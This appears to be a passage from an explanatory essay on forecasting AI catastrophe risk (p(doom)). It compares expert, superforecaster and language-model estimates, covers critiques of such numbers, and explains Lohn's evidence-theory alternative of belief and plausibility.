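| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. How strongly this counts against the superforecasters depends on how closely the questions are related. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. If all four depended on whether language models would improve quickly, they would be little more than a single question, and the combined ratio would be closer to 3.

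The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected carbon-capture plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The plants removed 0.01 million. The experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

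Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

FRI also compared how well people did on these questions with their views about long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. These results therefore give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI to the experts' 3%, or the reverse. But they aren't strong evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated, because a score based on 38 questions is partly luck, which makes a real correlation harder to detect.

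More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Forecasts about AI aren't always this far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

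### An expert panel and a dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030.

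In September the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a dashboard that puts a similar question to language models. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the dashboard takes the median answer of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Who forecast an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
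| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, the models' median is close to what the experts expect if progress is rapid. This may be because the models' forecasts assume rapid progress, but they were also made three months later, with newer information. The forecasts also varied between models, with Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

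Nobody can check these numbers soon, so both projects also include questions about smaller harms. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts thought that if such an event does happen, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031, which puts the overall chance by 2031 at about 16%. The panel's cybercrime forecasts can be checked even earlier. For 2026, the experts expected losses reported to the FBI to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

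Scoring here also depends on exact wording. The panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Harford suggests that small losses might tell us something about large ones. They probably do, but it's unclear how much. The blogger titotal tries this with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, using death tolls from more than 13,000 attacks. The tolls follow a clear statistical pattern, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the recorded tolls span about three powers of ten, so this means extending the pattern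 by another seven. If the pattern bends very slightly, the estimate could fall by a factor of 1,000. AI has caused far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and future systems may be dangerous in different ways from current ones.

### How good are the models at forecasting?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) trusts the dashboard partly because of ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Half of the test's questions are automatically written ones about data series, such as share prices, and half come from prediction sites. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, begins by splitting each question into smaller ones, but nobody has published a test of how much that step improves its forecasts.

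The human forecasts in the comparison are out of date, since FRI last collected superforecasts for the test in 2024 and has to adjust for the difference in questions since then. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. But a more recent contest supports FRI's conclusion. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

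So the models forecast ordinary events well. That doesn't mean they can accurately forecast a catastrophe with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in the next 12 months, the dashboard's current figure. By the formula above, researchers would need about 80,000 questions to distinguish that probability from 1 in 5,000.

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when FRI tested language models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The models have probably improved since then, but the researchers he spoke to thought they were still behind the top superforecasters. This weakness matters for anyone who wants a language model to fill in Carlsmith's chain, because every number after the first is conditional. FRI is building a better test with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing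 and play on many times to find the true conditional probabilities, which is impossible with real history.

The other gap is in forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. If they still are, their estimates of AI risk may be too low, to the extent that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But progress could also bring better safety methods, so correcting the risk estimates isn't simple.

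### The case that the numbers are guesses

People who give high estimates often admit that they are guessing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, put the risk at 10% to 20% in August 2026 but told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess" (both quoted in Scribner). Wright argues in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) that expressing a hunch as a statistic adds confusion to a fearful public debate.

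Wright points out that Hubinger, who now gives more than 10%, once gave about 80%. The two estimates are compatible, because the lower one was for AI killing everyone within ten years, while the higher one was for existential risk from AI, which is broader and had no such deadline. But the example supports Wright's complaint in another way, since most people who saw the lower estimate didn't know Hubinger had also given the higher one.

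Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. The forecaster can point to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or to a theory that predicts how often the event should happen. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate the effects of a big one. AI has no close precedent and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor describe the estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

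A forecaster could instead point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land wouldn't convince anyone. They also argue that you can't tell from an ordinary record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts before you could reliably tell who was better using the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, each would have to make about a hundred million.

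These numbers are so large partly because of how they set up the comparison. The two people forecast different events, and only one event in a hundred is rare enough for the 1% minimum to matter, so luck on the other 99 hides the difference. A researcher who looked only at events that the second forecaster had rated at 1% would need about 2,000 of them, since their true average is 0.5%. Worse exaggeration would be easier to spot. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and those forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. So researchers can test whether a person overrates rare events in general if they write enough questions. It's much harder to show that skill at forecasting bank failures and freak storms carries over to AI, and their objection still holds on that point.

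Caution alone can produce a high estimate. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high. Such errors have no natural limit. In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction in the next five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

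Harford objects that even an accurate number may not help. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it, though it needed to know about laptops. Someone with a correct p(doom) of 10% would likewise not know whether to worry about stolen models, careless developers or governments. A tree of conditional probabilities does address this objection because it describes how things might go wrong, which can be useful even if the total probability isn't.

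### Three replies

Defenders of p(doom) answer that people who reject the numbers still have to act, and their actions imply a probability. Suppose a safety measure costs c and would cut the risk p of a loss L by a fraction r. It is worth the cost if

p × r × L > c

If a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a $100 trillion loss, it breaks even when that risk is 0.02%. A government that believes those figures but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.02%.

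This is a good reply, but it proves less than its supporters sometimes want. The government only needs to judge whether the risk is above 0.02%, which doesn't require a precise p(doom). The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% are both above that threshold, so the disagreement between them doesn't affect the decision. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the break-even risk would be 2%, and the two medians would lead to opposite decisions. The calculation also becomes useless if L can grow without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if we count all the people who might ever live, even a minute risk justifies almost any policy.

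Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about probabilities. They argue more convincingly that, to be legitimate, a government that imposes heavy burdens on people must give them reasons they can examine. A 10% estimate from a forecaster with a good record isn't such a reason, even if the estimate is right.

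Another reply is that people can disagree without noticing because they use the same words for different probabilities. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "highly likely", their answers for the same phrase varied widely. Two people who both call AI risk "serious" might mean 1% and 50%, and they would discover this only by giving numbers. Numbers can be ambiguous too, as Hubinger's two estimates show, but stating the event and the deadline fixes most of that problem, while "serious" has no similar fix.

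On the subjective view, a probability can apply to an event that can happen only once, because it doesn't have to describe how often something happens. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance would consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this view. They think the numbers are meaningful but don't have enough evidence behind them.

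The ticket test works poorly for extinction because nobody would be alive to collect, so the closest substitute would be a loan. Someone who sees a 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years should be willing to pay about one percentage point more interest per year on a ten-year loan than someone who sees no risk. But people's borrowing costs differ by more than that for ordinary reasons, so it would be hard to infer even a sincere pessimist's estimate from their borrowing.

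### Leaving room for ignorance

A single number also can't show how much its author doesn't know. Lohn (2026) proposes using two other measures alongside it, both from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The proposal appears in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington.

His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents your ignorance of the other three sides, and seeing one of them would shrink it.

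For AI risk, Lohn would split each expert's view into three shares that add up to 100%: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Belief is the share for a catastrophe, and plausibility is that share plus ignorance.

This can change what a disagreement seems to be about. FRI's skeptics and concerned participants gave probabilities that differed by a factor of about 250. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the skeptics had strong evidence against it (49.95%) and the concerned group had almost none (0.15%). In that case, they should argue about reasons to expect safety, not about reasons to expect disaster. We don't know whether this was the case, because nobody asked them for their shares.

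Suppose expert A assigns 10% to evidence for a catastrophe, 50% to evidence against it and 40% to ignorance, while expert B assigns 30%, 20% and 50%. Evidence theory combines their judgments by multiplying each of A's shares by each of B's.

| | B: for (30%) | B: against (20%) | B: ignorance (50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A: for (10%)** | 3% for | 2% conflict | 5% for |
| **A: against (50%)** | 15% conflict | 10% against | 25% against |
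| **A: ignorance (40%)** | 12% for | 8% against | 20% ignorance |

Where one expert has evidence and the other doesn't know, the cell counts toward the side the evidence supports. The cells add up to 20% for, 43% against, 20% ignorance and 17% conflict. Analysts can treat the conflict as more ignorance (Yager's rule) or discard it and scale the rest up to 100% (Dempster's rule).

Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. If they have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the two experts' figures for each share and scales the results to add up to 100%.

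| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yager's rule | 20% | 57% |
| Dempster's rule | 24% | 48% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 18% | 66% |

The choice of rule matters more with a larger group. If ten experts each have 15% evidence for a catastrophe and none against, the first two rules give a combined Belief of 80%, while pooling leaves it at 15%. A Belief of 80% would be reasonable if the experts had made ten separate discoveries, but far too high if they had all read Carlsmith's report. People who study AI risk mostly know the same arguments, so pooling is the safer default.

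Dempster's rule can also give badly wrong results when experts disagree strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule makes the tumour certain, because it's the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results.

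An interactive tool could replace each slider with a bar that the user divides into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. If someone gives each of Carlsmith's six premises 30%, 10% and 60%, each premise has a Belief of 30% and a Plausibility of 90%. If the evidence for each premise is separate, the tool can multiply the six Beliefs together and the six Plausibilities together, which gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07% and a Plausibility of 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%. The gap between the two represents ignorance, and the user could narrow it most by learning more about the premises with the largest shares of ignorance.

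The tool shouldn't turn that band back into a single p(doom), because the same evidence from the user can produce very different numbers depending on the method. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it, leaving out ignorance. Applied to each of the six premises, it gives 75%, and multiplying those together gives 18%. Applied to the finished chain, it gives 0.16%. Splitting the ignorance on each premise evenly between yes and no gives 60% per premise and 4.7% overall.

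A range from 0.07% to 53% is also nearly impossible to prove wrong. Lohn says that accuracy isn't his main reason for moving away from probabilities, and that his shares are still attempts to quantify something nobody knows. He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. A website that did the same could represent ignorance about the premises nobody can check and still score its users' ordinary probabilities on questions that will be answered next year.
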